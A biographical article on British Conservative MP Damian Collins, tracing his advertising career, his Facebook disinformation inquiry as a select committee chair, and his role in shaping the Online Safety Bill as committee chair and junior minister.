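# Damian Collins: Conservative MP, select committee chair and technology minister

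## From advertising to Parliament, 1996 to 2016

Damian Collins (born 1974) is a British Conservative politician who represented Folkestone and Hythe, on the Kent coast, in the House of Commons from 2010 to 2024. Before that he worked in advertising. His best-known work in Parliament was an inquiry into Facebook and disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive. He later chaired the committee that examined the draft Online Safety Bill, and was the minister in charge of the bill for less than four months in 2022. It became the Online Safety Act 2023, which gives online platforms duties over illegal content and content harmful to children.

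Collins's career is of interest mainly because he worked on the same problem, what the law should require of large online platforms, in three different roles. He was first a critic of the government, then an examiner of its draft law, and finally a minister. The different powers of each role explain much of what he could and could not get done.

Published biographies differ on some of the dates. For his time in Parliament, the list below follows UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*. That page leaves out his first spell on the culture committee, so the dates for that come from UK Parliament's *Damian Collins*.

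- 1996 to 1999: Conservative Research Department, the party's policy and briefing staff
- 1999 to 2008: M&C Saatchi, a London advertising agency
- From 2008: senior counsel at Lexington Communications, a public affairs firm
- 6 May 2010 to 30 May 2024: MP for Folkestone and Hythe
- 12 July 2010 to 29 October 2012, and again from 2015: member of the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee
- September 2012 to July 2014: parliamentary private secretary (an unpaid aide) to Theresa Villiers, the Northern Ireland Secretary
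- From July 2014: parliamentary private secretary to Philip Hammond, the Foreign Secretary
- 19 October 2016 to 3 May 2017, and 12 July 2017 to 6 November 2019: chair of the culture committee
- From 27 July 2021: chair of the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill
- 8 July to 27 October 2022: parliamentary under-secretary of state at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS)
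- By 2025: head of the public policy practice at the law firm Geradin Partners, according to MyData's *Damian Collins*, a conference biography

Select committees lapse when Parliament dissolves for a general election, which explains the gap in 2017. The department added "Digital" to its name that year and the committee followed, so the committee appears in the records under two names.

### What each job allows

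A backbencher is an MP who holds no post in the government or the opposition leadership. Backbenchers vote on bills, propose amendments, speak in debates and question ministers. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so a backbencher's own bill seldom becomes law unless ministers want it to. But backbenchers can vote against their party without risking a government job.

Select committees give backbenchers a collective voice. Each departmental committee examines one government department. It picks its own subjects, calls witnesses, takes evidence in public and publishes recommendations that the government must answer but need not accept. In Whale's 2017 interview, *Damian Collins*, Collins accepted that a select committee is "not an executive body" and cannot carry out its own proposals.

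The parties divide the select committee chairs among themselves, and the whole House then elects an MP to each one. A Conservative candidate needs 15 signatures from Conservative MPs to stand, according to UK Parliament's *Timetable for election of five select committee chairs announced* (2016). The parties fill the other committee seats through internal ballots, roughly in proportion to their strength in the House, according to a parliamentary notice reposted by IHBC. A candidate in a contested election may well need votes from other parties, and the winner has to run a committee on which several parties sit.

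Collins chaired a joint committee, which has members from both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. It carried out pre-legislative scrutiny, the examination of a draft bill before the government formally introduces it in Parliament. This is a good time to ask for changes because ministers can still rewrite the draft without a public defeat, though the committee cannot alter the text itself.

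Parliamentary under-secretary of state is the lowest of the three main ranks of UK government minister. Someone in this job looks after part of a department's work, answers for it in the Commons and may take a bill through its detailed stages, which gives them real influence over wording and timing. But the senior minister and the cabinet settle the main lines of policy, and a junior minister who cannot defend them in public has to resign. The prime minister can also end the appointment at any time. Even so, Collins told Whale that, like everyone in politics, he would be interested in a chance to carry out in government what his committee had recommended.

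### Advertising and the search for a seat

Collins studied modern history at Oxford, where he was president of the university's Conservative association in 1995. He joined the Conservative Research Department in 1996. His first jobs in the party were as a desk officer and press officer, according to *Damian Collins*, a page by Champions Speakers, an agency that books him for talks.

He moved to M&C Saatchi in 1999. Champions Speakers lists him as account manager from that year, account director from 2001 and managing director of a company called Influence from 2005. An account manager handles a client's daily business, and an account director is responsible for the whole relationship. Collins created Influence within the M&C Saatchi group, and it ran campaigns on political, social and economic issues, according to Campbell (2017) in *Damian Collins*, a profile for the Royal Television Society.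 Campbell calls this field "issues-based marketing" but names no clients. In 2008 Collins left for Lexington Communications and stayed there until he entered Parliament.

Campbell links Collins's advertising career to a speech Collins gave at the Oxford Media Convention in early 2017. In it he proposed to fight false news by "controlling the money supply online". He argued that advertisers should stop spending until they could find out where their money was going, and that they had a strong reason to care because appearing beside illicit material would damage their brands. Nine days later the marketing group Havas announced it was pulling its advertising from Google and YouTube. Campbell finds the speech prescient and is not surprised that a former advertising man understood media buying, the purchase of advertising space. The profile does not suggest that Havas acted because of the speech.

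While working at the agency, Collins was also political officer of the Bow Group, a Conservative think tank, in 2003 and 2004, and he contributed to its 2006 book *Conservative Revival*. At the general election of May 2005 he stood in Northampton North, where he won 30.8% of the vote and came second to the sitting Labour MP, Sally Keeble. Mace Magazine's *Damian Collins* records that *Esquire* named him as one of the Conservatives' likely new faces, and in May 2006 he won a place on the party's "A-list".

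This was a list of favoured candidates that David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, had introduced to change the look of a parliamentary party with only 17 women in it. Half of those on it were women and a tenth came from ethnic minorities. Local parties in winnable seats were meant to choose from it. Folkestone and Hythe was a safe seat that had elected Conservatives since its creation in 1950. Michael Howard, Cameron's predecessor as leader, had held it in 2005 by 11,680 votes, and he announced in March 2006 that he would stand down at the next election.

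The Liberal Democrats' *Folkestone and Hythe Conservative PPC Selection Update* (2006) listed the three finalists as Harriett Baldwin, Laura Sandys and Collins, with the vote due on 13 July. Party members chose Collins, then 32. The reaction was more about Cameron than about Collins. *A-list scorned as white man picked for Howard’s seat*, a politics.co.uk report from the next day, quoted the Labour chairwoman, Hazel Blears, who said the selection was a test of whether the Conservatives had changed and that they had failed it. All three finalists were on the A-list, so the local party had followed Cameron's scheme and still picked a man. Ten of the 32 candidates the party had chosen by then were women.

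Howard advised his successor to "work hard and take nothing for granted", according to a BBC report cited in the Liberal Democrats' *Tories Select Northampton Damian for Folkestone & Hythe*. Collins had to wait almost four years for the general election. In 2009 he launched the Conservative Arts and Creative Industries Network, which put people from those industries in touch with Conservative MPs and, once the party was in government, with culture ministers.

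### Four election wins

Collins won the seat in 2010 and held it three times. The votes, shares and majorities in this table come from UK Parliament's *Damian Collins Elections won*.

| General election | Votes | Share | Majority | Party in second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | 26,109 | 49.4% | 10,122 | Liberal Democrats |
| 7 May 2015 | 26,323 | 47.9% | 13,797 | UKIP |
| 8 June 2017 | 32,197 | 54.7% | 15,411 | Labour |
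| 12 December 2019 | 35,483 | 60.1% | 21,337 | Labour |

Collins's first majority was about 1,500 smaller than Howard's last one. In 2015 his share of the vote fell, but his majority grew because the opposition vote was split. The Liberal Democrats dropped from 30.3% to 8.9%, and UKIP, which campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, came second with only 22.8%. UKIP fell to 4.4% in 2017, when Collins and Labour both gained. In 2019 Collins won by 36 percentage points, but he lost to Labour in 2024.

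### A backbencher and an aide

Collins used his first Commons speech, on 27 May 2010, to support a new nuclear power station at Dungeness in his constituency. Less than seven weeks later he joined the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, where he made most of his early reputation. The Industry Forum's *Damian Collins MP* lists his work on inquiries into phone hacking at News International's newspapers, football governance, gambling, the future of the BBC and press regulation.

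A 2012 hearing gives an idea of his manner. The committee was questioning George Entwistle, then head of the BBC, about whether the corporation had tried to cover up sexual abuse by the presenter Jimmy Savile. Entwistle was vague about how much he had known of an unaired investigation by the BBC programme *Newsnight*. According to Campbell, Collins told Entwistle, "You sound like James Murdoch now," referring to the newspaper executive who had appeared ignorant of the phone hacking at his own company.

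Collins had become parliamentary private secretary to Villiers in September 2012 and had given up his committee seat on 29 October. These aides carry messages and opinions between a minister and the party's backbenchers. *Parliamentary private secretaries*, a politics.co.uk list of the 2010 appointments, notes that all of them are MPs and that the position is unpaid. They have no authority over policy, but the party expects them to vote with the government as ministers do. Parliament does not count the job as a government post, and its record of Collins's career omits both his spells as an aide.

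Working as a minister's aide appeals to MPs because it can lead to a ministerial job. Whitehouse Consulting's *Ministerial bag carrier or valuable eyes and ears* (2014), which lists Collins as Hammond's aide that July, describes such posts as a training ground for ministers of the near future. Collins returned to the culture committee in 2015 and became a minister in 2022.

### FIFA, Philip Sassoon and the referendum

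Football had become one of Collins's main subjects. In January 2015, after a panel discussion at the European Parliament, he launched New FIFA Now, a group campaigning to reform football's world governing body. He launched it with Bonita Mersiades, formerly head of corporate and public affairs at Football Federation Australia, and the businessman Jaimie Fuller. FIFA faced repeated allegations of corruption, including over the award of the 2018 and 2022 World Cups to Russia and Qatar. The group wanted an independent reform committee, outside the control of any government, to deal with the allegations and make FIFA's finances more open.

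After several football officials were arrested in May 2015, FIFA set up its own reform committee, drawn largely from the sport's continental confederations. Collins remained unconvinced by bodies that investigate themselves. He told Whale in 2017 that he had grown slightly cynical about people in authority in sport, especially in international bodies, when they would not recognise their own organisations' failures. He also argued that a country should lose the right to host the World Cup, even at that late stage, if there was proof of vote buying in its bid.

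Collins's first book, *Charmed Life: The Phenomenal World of Philip Sassoon*, is a biography of an interwar politician and society host. It came out in 2016, and HarperCollins published it, according to the Royal Television Society's *Damian Collins MP*. The politics.co.uk profile *Collins, Damian* points out a local connection, as Sassoon had himself been MP for Hythe.

Collins campaigned to remain in the European Union in the June 2016 referendum. An estimated 63% of voters in his constituency chose to leave, compared with 52% nationally. He accepted the result. KentOnline reported that within about a week of the vote he was backing Theresa May, another Remain supporter, for the party leadership as a serious figure who could "lead and unite our country". Three years later he backed Boris Johnson, who had led the Leave campaign, and described himself as a Remain voter who had always kept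 his election pledge to honour the result.

When May formed her government, she made Jesse Norman, the Conservative chair of the culture committee, a minister, which left the chair vacant. Collins won the election to replace him, and his first term began on 19 October 2016, according to UK Parliament.

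## Chairing the select committee, 2016 to 2019

Collins became chair after beating another Conservative, Helen Grant, by 302 votes to 230 in a secret ballot of MPs. He had also stood in June 2015, when he came fourth of five candidates. After the 2017 general election, nobody stood against him.

### How an inquiry runs

Once the members have agreed on a subject, they invite written evidence and question witnesses. The chair then presents a draft report, which the members review paragraph by paragraph and can amend. They expect the government to reply within two months. By early 2019 Collins's committee had five Conservative MPs, five Labour MPs and one Scottish National Party MP, so the Conservatives were in a minority.

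The Commons also gives its committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". Kennon (2018) explains in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* that committees begin with informal requests, and almost all witnesses comply. If a witness refuses, the committee can issue a formal order. If the witness ignores that too, the committee can report a possible contempt to the House, which may ask its Committee of Privileges to investigate and propose a punishment.

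Kennon, a former Clerk of Committees in the Commons, doubts that a committee could propose much punishment. The House last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880, and Kennon thinks it would need new legislation to do either again. A committee also cannot serve an order on someone outside the UK. In 2011 Irene Rosenfeld, the American head of Kraft Foods, refused to answer MPs' questions about the takeover of Cadbury. Rupert Murdoch did appear that year to answer questions about phone hacking, presumably because he had large business interests in Britain.

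### From "fake news" to Cambridge Analytica

The disinformation inquiry opened on 15 September 2017, according to UK Parliament's dated list of the inquiry's papers, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*. That autumn, Collins wrote to Twitter and to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about accounts linked to Russia. The committee heard first from academics and journalists, then from advertisers, and then from executives from Google, Facebook and Twitter. The inquiry was originally titled "fake news", but the members changed the title because people had begun to use the phrase for any report they disliked.

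On 27 February 2018 the committee questioned Alexander Nix, chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The following month, with Collins's inquiry already under way, newspapers revealed how the company had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and the story became a worldwide scandal. Within weeks the committee heard from Christopher Wylie and Brittany Kaiser, who had both worked with the company, and from Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge University researcher whose app had collected the data. Nix, by then no longer chief executive, gave evidence again in June.

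The collection depended on Facebook's application programming interface (API), a set of tools for exchanging data between programs, which let outside developers build apps that requested Facebook data. Under the first version, introduced in 2010, someone who installed an app could give it access to their friends' information as well as their own. The friends did not have to install anything, and might have restricted their profiles to "friends only".

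Kogan's company, GSR, offered a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 300,000 people installed it, and through them GSR reached a far larger number of their friends. It then passed data to Cambridge Analytica. City AM's *Facebook documents* puts the total at 87 million users. Facebook announced a more restrictive API in 2014, but the new API could not recover data that developers had already copied.

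In its final report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), the DCMS Committee blamed Facebook's policies as well as Kogan. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had complained in 2011 that apps could read data users believed they had kept private. Facebook settled and agreed to obtain consent before sharing data with third parties. The committee argued that the scandal would not have happened if Facebook had fully complied. Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president, told the committee that the company's privacy controls amounted to consent, but accepted that others would dispute this.

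By the end of the inquiry, the committee had held 23 evidence sessions, heard 73 witnesses and asked more than 4,350 questions. It published an interim report in July 2018 and its final report on 18 February 2019. The minutes record no vote against any of the final report's 317 paragraphs, though only six of the committee's 11 members attended the meeting.

### The Six4Three documents

Six4Three was an American company whose app, Pikini, let people search Facebook for photographs of users in bikinis, as Tech Monitor reported. The company sued Facebook in California in 2015 after losing access to friends' data. Facebook had to disclose internal emails for the case, but a court order barred Six4Three from passing them on.

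Six4Three's *Plaintiff's Brief in Response to November 20, 2018 Order* (2018), filed with the Californian court, recounts day by day how Collins got the sealed documents. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr told Six4Three's managing director, Ted Kramer, that she would like to raise the case with Collins. Kramer sent Collins the public filings in October 2018. Collins asked for the sealed documents in November, and Kramer refused, citing the court order.

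On 19 November Kramer arrived in London on other business, which put him within the committee's jurisdiction. The committee ordered him to produce the papers by 5pm the next day, and he again refused. Collins reissued the order with a deadline of 11am on 21 November, and the Serjeant at Arms, the Commons officer responsible for security, delivered it to Kramer at his hotel. When that deadline passed, the committee reported him to the House.

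Accounts of the next few hours differ. Fortune (2018) reported that Kramer "was escorted to Parliament". According to Six4Three, he went on his own and without a lawyer, hoping to persuade Collins to drop the demand. Collins and his staff spent two hours explaining the procedure and told him he could face fines or imprisonment. Kramer panicked, searched a folder on his laptop for files with relevant names, and copied them to a USB drive for Collins.

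Six4Three had to explain to a judge why its managing director, Kramer, had broken a court order, so it had good reason to emphasise the pressure on him. Kennon finds it "inconceivable" that any parliamentary official had authority to threaten Kramer with a fine or prison, but Collins was an MP, not an official, so this does not establish what he told Kramer. If Six4Three's account is right, Kramer obeyed the parliamentary order largely because he did not know how long it had been since the House had fined or imprisoned anyone.

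Facebook and Six4Three's lawyers both asked for the papers back. Collins told the lawyers that he had already looked at the papers and that they were of significant interest to the inquiry. On 5 December the committee published about 250 pages of them. Facebook had little prospect of stopping publication in the British courts, which will not question proceedings in Parliament.

The emails showed Facebook's managers discussing how to make money from access to users' data:

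- Facebook had "whitelisted" some companies, letting them keep access to friends' data after it restricted other developers. One email from November 2013 referred to 5,200 whitelisted apps. Netflix, Airbnb and Lyft were among the companies with special access.
- In October 2012 Zuckerberg suggested charging developers around $0.10 per user a year to read data, which they could offset by buying advertising.
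- A September 2013 email proposed telling developers to spend $250,000 a year on mobile advertising to keep their access.
- When Twitter launched its video app Vine in January 2013, a manager proposed cutting off its access to Facebook friends' data that day. Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it."
- In 2015 an employee called a plan to collect Android users' call and text records "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective".

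Facebook complained that the emails had been taken out of context, according to bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove*. Zuckerberg posted a reply within four hours. He wrote that the emails were only part of the company's discussions, that the 2014 changes had shut out "sketchy apps" like Kogan's, and that some of the developers it had removed were now suing to regain access.

Zuckerberg's point about context was fair, because the papers came from one side in a lawsuit and some of the emails record ideas rather than decisions. By November 2012, for instance, he was leaning towards giving developers free access to data on friends who used the same app, provided they let users share content back to Facebook. But he did not explain the whitelisting or the decision on Vine in his reply. The committee also noted that, despite specific requests, Facebook had not named any business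 it had excluded for a serious data breach.

The committee went further and concluded that Facebook had "intentionally and knowingly violated both data privacy and anti-competition laws". A select committee cannot make such a legal finding. It had heard Facebook's witnesses, but it had not tested the emails as a court would. The papers gave regulators a strong reason to investigate, and the committee's conclusion would have been easier to defend if it had said only that.

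Collins's methods also drew criticism. CJR, an American journalism review, called Parliament's jurisdiction over a visiting American "questionable". Kennon accepted that the committee had apparently followed standard procedure but did not think it felt like "a good precedent". If the lawsuit had been in an English court, Parliament's rule against interfering in live cases would have stopped the committee from seeking the papers. Kennon feared that using the power this way could weaken the case for keeping it.

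The committee replied that the step was "unusual, but lawful" and that the documents mattered to regulators as well as MPs. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, agreed that they would be of interest. This is a reasonable defence of publication, but it doesn't really address Kennon's worry about the precedent.

### Two witnesses who stayed away

Zuckerberg refused three invitations to give evidence. Facebook sent other people instead, including its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, who faced more than 400 questions in April 2018. The committee complained that Facebook's witnesses were badly briefed and that the company's follow-up letters left questions unanswered. It accused Zuckerberg of showing contempt for Parliament, and his refusals brought him some bad publicity. He faced no legal penalty, and the committee could not serve an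 order on him while he was in California.

Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the EU referendum, lived in Britain, so the committee could use its formal powers. It reported him to the House in June 2018, and the House ordered him to agree a date for a hearing. When he did not comply, MPs referred the matter to the Committee of Privileges on 28 June. European Sources Online's *Disinformation and 'fake news'* records that Cummings then leaked the interim report days before its release and accused the committee of "dishonesty".

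The Privileges Committee reported on 27 March 2019, according to a list of DCMS Committee announcements. It found Cummings in contempt and recommended an admonishment, or formal reprimand, which the House approved in April. In July Boris Johnson appointed him a senior adviser in Downing Street.

### The International Grand Committee

Collins also responded to Zuckerberg's absence by bringing in other parliaments. On 27 November 2018 he chaired what he called an International Grand Committee, with 24 members from nine countries. All 11 members of his committee took part. Canada and Singapore sent three representatives each, Ireland two, and Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, France and Latvia one each. Parliamentarians from abroad had not joined a committee at Westminster in this way since 1933.

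Zuckerberg still did not attend, but at the seven-hour hearing Allan admitted that Zuckerberg and "all of us" had known developers could still obtain friends' data after the 2011 settlement. Allan maintained that this access was consistent with the settlement. Ashkan Soltani, formerly the FTC's chief technologist, told the same hearing that he believed Facebook was violating it.

The representatives signed a set of principles for regulating technology companies. The group met again in Ottawa in May 2019, in Dublin that November and online in December 2020. Zuckerberg ignored a summons to the Ottawa meeting, so the Canadian committee issued an open-ended summons in case he entered the country. In Dublin the members called for a pause in microtargeted political advertising containing false information. The declarations could not bind governments or companies, but the meetings connected politicians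 from different countries who were working on the same problem.

### What the government accepted

When the final report came out, Collins used the House of Commons' *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019) to call for "a radical shift in the balance of power" between platforms and the public. The report warned against letting companies like Facebook behave like "digital gangsters". Its main proposal was an independent regulator to enforce a compulsory code, with the power to demand information and seek large fines.

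In April 2019 the government published its Online Harms White Paper, which set out plans for legislation. It replied to the committee on 9 May. The table below uses two summaries of that reply, *Government publishes response to Committee report on Disinformation* (2019) by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, and *DCMS Select Committee publishes Government's Response to its final report on Disinformation* by the law firm Wiggin.

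| The committee's recommendation | The government's position in 2019 |
|---|---|
| A compulsory code and an independent regulator | Agreed in substance. The White Paper proposed a legal duty of care towards users, with codes of practice |
| Large fines for breaches | Agreed |
| A regulator that can demand information and take up individual complaints | Agreed to new powers, but not to individual complaints |
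| A new legal category for technology companies, neither platform nor publisher | Rejected |
| Investigations into Facebook's data and competition practices | Declined to order them, leaving competition cases to the Competition and Markets Authority |
| An audit of the social media advertising market | Agreed, and wrote to the authority to encourage one |
| Clear labels showing who paid for online political adverts | Announced plans for a digital imprint |
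| A review of the law protecting elections from foreign influence | Rejected, though it agreed that platforms should be open about interference |

The government took up most of the plan for a regulator but was much less willing to investigate Facebook or past interference in elections. The committee deserves only part of the credit for the White Paper, which ministers were already preparing. Ministers were also under pressure over the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose Instagram account contained material about self-harm and suicide. But Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary, had told the committee that its report would help with the White Paper. In July 2019 the government thanked the committee for "invaluable contributions" on internet safety, in a reply printed in the DCMS Committee's *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019). The plans eventually became the Online Safety Act.

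The committee set up a sub-committee on disinformation. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th April 2019* (2019), Collins called it an "institutional home" for the work.

### How the findings held up

Regulators later supported much of what the committee found about Facebook. Denham fined the company £500,000 in October 2018, the maximum under the old law, for letting apps harvest data without informed consent and failing to keep it safe. Facebook appealed, arguing that there was no evidence anyone had shared British users' data. Denham answered that companies had to protect data whether or not harm followed. Facebook dropped the appeal in 2019 and paid without admitting liability. That July it also agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken the 2011 order.

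In October 2020 Denham wrote to the committee with the final findings of her investigation. She had found no evidence that Cambridge Analytica had worked on the EU referendum campaign, beyond some early enquiries involving data from UKIP. The company's methods were mostly well known and used widely available technology, and some of its own staff had doubted their accuracy.

Collins's committee had warned that online manipulation threatened "the very fabric of our democracy". It had also described a close working relationship between Cambridge Analytica and AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked for Vote Leave. Denham's letter leaves little reason to think that Cambridge Analytica changed the referendum result. The company did misuse data, however, and Denham had already said she would have imposed a substantial fine on it had it not been in administration. The committee had far better evidence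 of this misuse than of any effect on votes.

### Other inquiries

The committee's 2019 report on immersive and addictive technologies recommended that the law treat loot boxes, which are in-game purchases with random contents, as games of chance under the Gambling Act 2005. The government decided against this in July 2022, the month Collins joined the department as a minister. The report also recommended that the planned online harms rules treat the malicious creation and distribution of deepfake videos as harmful content. Deepfakes are realistic but fabricated video, sound or images of a person, made with AI.

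The inquiry into doping in sport followed investigations by *The Sunday Times* and the German broadcaster ARD. The committee's 2018 report concluded that Team Sky, a cycling team, had crossed an ethical line by using permitted medicines to improve performance. The team denied this.

In 2019 Collins opened an inquiry into reality television after the deaths of a guest on *The Jeremy Kyle Show* and two former *Love Island* contestants. Kyle refused to appear before the committee. Ofcom, the communications regulator, later proposed rules requiring broadcasters to take "due care" of programme participants.

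The committee found evidence of pay discrimination at the BBC and then examined free television licences for people over 75. It blamed both the BBC and the government for the opaque 2015 negotiations that had made the BBC responsible for the benefit. The BBC ended free licences for most over-75s in August 2020.

### Losing the chair

Collins's term as chair ended when Parliament dissolved on 6 November 2019. After the general election he stood for the post again, against Julian Knight, a Conservative who had sat on the committee under him. Knight won by 283 votes to 274 on 29 January 2020. The DCMS Committee's *Formal Minutes Session 2019-21* show Knight in the chair on 3 March, by which time Collins was no longer a member of the committee.

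## The Online Safety Bill, as committee chair and as minister

According to *Regulating online harms*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2022), the government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. The draft covered search engines and "user-to-user" services, meaning sites and apps where people see what other users post. All of them would have to assess the risk of illegal content and deal with it. Services that children were likely to use would also have to protect them from harmful material.

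Clause 11 of the draft placed a further duty on the largest and riskiest services, known as Category 1. They would have to state in their terms and conditions how they treated content that was lawful but might harm adults, usually called "legal but harmful", and then follow those terms. Ofcom would write codes of practice and could fine companies that failed in their duties.

Ministers said nobody had attempted such comprehensive regulation of the sector before, and they wanted MPs and peers to test the drafting before the bill began its formal passage. In July the two Houses agreed to appoint a joint committee of six peers and six MPs. UK Parliament lists the MPs as Collins, Debbie Abrahams, Darren Jones, John Nicolson, Dean Russell and Suzanne Webb. The committee chose Collins as chair on 27 July and had to report by 10 December.

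After losing the chair of the culture committee, Collins helped to found Infotagion, a fact-checking service for claims about Covid-19, in March 2020. That September he joined the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of Facebook's critics named after the company's own Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts. He was therefore already a declared opponent of one of the main companies the draft bill would regulate when he began work on it.

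### The joint committee's report

In little more than three months, the committee reviewed more than 230 pieces of written evidence, heard over 50 witnesses in 11 sessions and visited Brussels, as Walsh (2021) noted with approval in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*.

Wired-Gov's *Government responds to Joint Committee’s recommended improvements to Online Safety Bill* (2022) names the best-known witnesses, including Ian Russell, the father of Molly Russell; the footballer Rio Ferdinand; and Frances Haugen and Sophie Zhang, former Facebook employees who had spoken out against the company. Haugen, who had copied thousands of internal documents before leaving, argued that Facebook pushed people towards more extreme material by ranking posts by how much reaction they provoked. This mattered for the bill because it suggested that removing individual posts would not be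 enough if the service's design kept promoting similar ones.

The members agreed their report unanimously and published it on 14 December 2021. Collins summed up its main principle in a statement quoted in the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Joint committee reports on draft Online Safety Bill*: "What’s illegal offline should be regulated online." The committee wanted the bill to name particular crimes and closely related harms, so that companies did not have to decide for themselves what counted as harmful. It also wanted companies to reduce foreseeable risks in the design of their services.

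The principle only helps if the law already forbids the behaviour. Collins accepted this, and Dawood (2021) reported in the *New Statesman* that he wanted more online behaviour made illegal. The committee backed several new offences proposed by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. These included cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted sexual image), encouraging serious self-harm, and sending flashing images to people with epilepsy to cause a seizure.

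Full Fact (2021), a fact-checking charity, praised the attempt to make the bill proportionate but thought that "real questions" remained about freedom of expression.

### What the government changed

The government introduced the bill on 17 March 2022 and replied to the committee the same day. In the *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022), ministers said they had adopted 66 of the committee's recommendations. Collins was "very glad" that they had taken up so many. The table shows five of the more important ones.

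| What the committee wanted | What the government did in March 2022 |
|---|---|
| A list in the bill of crimes that platforms must act against | Accepted. The list included fraud, hate crime and assisting suicide, but not the new offence of sending harmful false messages, because it depends on the sender's intent |
| Paid-for adverts brought within the bill | Accepted for scam adverts on Category 1 services and large search engines. Other harmful adverts went to a separate review |
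| All pornography sites made to keep children out | Accepted, through a new duty for those sites |
| Binding codes of practice from Ofcom | Refused. Companies could use other methods if these protected users effectively |
| A senior "Safety Controller" at each company, criminally liable for repeated and systemic failures | Refused. The government instead brought forward an offence for managers whose company fails to give Ofcom information, from at least two years after the bill became law to about two months |

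The treatment of legal but harmful content was the most contentious issue. The committee wanted to replace Clause 11 with a narrower but stronger duty. Companies would have to reduce the risk from a fixed list of harms, including threats, racist and other discriminatory abuse, the promotion of self-harm and eating disorders, and disinformation likely to endanger public health or undermine elections. Ofcom would set out how in a binding code.

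Ministers rejected the committee's proposed duty, arguing that it would make companies suppress legal speech, give Ofcom too much say over what people could publish, and forbid on social media what newspapers were free to print. They kept their own clause and tightened it. Category 1 companies would now have to address only harms that ministers listed in regulations approved by both Houses. Their terms would have to state whether they banned, limited, allowed or promoted each kind of content. Adults would also get tools to filter what they saw and to avoid users who had not verified their identity.

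The figure of 66 overstates the committee's success. The government agreed to add crimes, scam adverts and pornography sites to the bill, which were real gains, but it mostly refused to change who held power under the new system. It rejected binding codes, an ombudsman for users' complaints and a permanent joint committee on digital regulation. It also kept the culture secretary's power to make Ofcom change a code for reasons of public policy, which the committee had wanted to remove.

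### Minister for the bill

Collins became a minister on 8 July 2022, the day after Boris Johnson announced that he would resign as prime minister. Chris Philp, who had been taking the bill through the Commons, had resigned in protest at Johnson's leadership. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy* lists online harms, technology policy, online advertising, the Office for AI and gambling among Collins's responsibilities. He recalled in a debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that his brief also covered AI and copyright.

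Four days later he was at the despatch box for the bill's report stage, when the whole House considers amendments. The debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *80 Damian Collins debates*, opened warmly. Jeremy Wright, culture secretary when the white paper came out, said MPs "could not be more relieved" to see him there. Collins asked them to think of him as a poacher turned gamekeeper.

As a minister, Collins soon had to defend the government's decision to reject his own committee's plan for legal but harmful content. Margaret Hodge, a Labour MP, pointed out that the committee had wanted minimum standards for such content and that she could not find them in the bill. Collins answered that the committee had wanted duties based on existing law, and that the bill now had them. This was true of criminal content, but Hodge had asked about legal content.

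He could speak more freely about which companies should face the strictest duties. The committee had wanted to replace categories based largely on size with a fuller assessment of risk, so that small but dangerous sites did not escape those duties. Labour made the same complaint, naming 4chan and BitChute. Collins said he personally agreed that the categories needed reviewing, and that the government had promised to review them.

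He also had to correct his account of a principle he had championed. He had told MPs that companies should act against any criminal offence online, even one not on the bill's priority list. The correction, in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Corrections* (2022), added that an offence outside the list had to have "an individual victim", so the bill did not cover everything that was illegal offline. In the same debate, another Conservative, Henry Smith, had asked about films of animal cruelty, a crime that need not have a human victim.

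### The free-speech dispute

David Davis, a former Conservative cabinet minister, argued against the bill that day. He said companies would remove anything doubtful, because leaving a post up could bring a huge fine for failing in their duties, while taking it down would cost them almost nothing. He did not claim that the bill ordered companies to delete legal speech, but he thought this incentive could make it "the biggest accidental curtailment of free speech in modern history".

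Davis disputed that the duties on legal content were only about transparency. He argued that once companies had to announce a policy on such content, campaigners would press them to make it stricter, and the law would then require them to enforce it. He cited the government's own impact assessment, in which the government expected the bill to increase content moderation and treated a fall in legal but harmful content as a measure of success.

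Collins replied that neither the government nor Ofcom could make a company remove legal speech. Platforms already decided what to take down "behind closed doors in California", and nobody outside could check whether they followed their own rules. The bill would make them publish those rules and follow them, which he thought would give users more protection than they had.

Collins was right about the text, but he did not really deal with companies' incentive to remove too much. Ministers had warned in March that the committee's proposed duty could have a "chilling effect", as companies might remove harmless material to be safe. The duty they kept was weaker, so the risk was smaller, but they had accepted that companies might behave in the way Davis feared. Davis's best example also helped Collins. A social media company had suspended Davis for 24 hours over speeches about vaccine passports,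 with no such law in force. Companies were already removing too much, and Collins wanted to expose this kind of decision.

### The bill stalls

MPs were due to finish the report stage the following week, but the government postponed the bill until the autumn. Labour had tabled a motion of no confidence in the government and the prime minister, and ministers had to find time for a confidence debate. The BBC's *Online Safety Bill put on hold until new prime minister in place* quoted a government source, who said that either this bill or the Northern Ireland Protocol Bill had to give way, and "the Online Safety Bill lost out".

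Some Conservatives were pleased. The bill had broad support across the House, but it had become an issue in the Conservative leadership contest. Frodsham (2022) reported in *Tory leadership hopeful says Online Safety Bill 'in no fit state'* that Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate, had said the bill was in no fit state to become law. Rishi Sunak told a leadership hustings that he would want to go over the legal but harmful provisions as prime minister.

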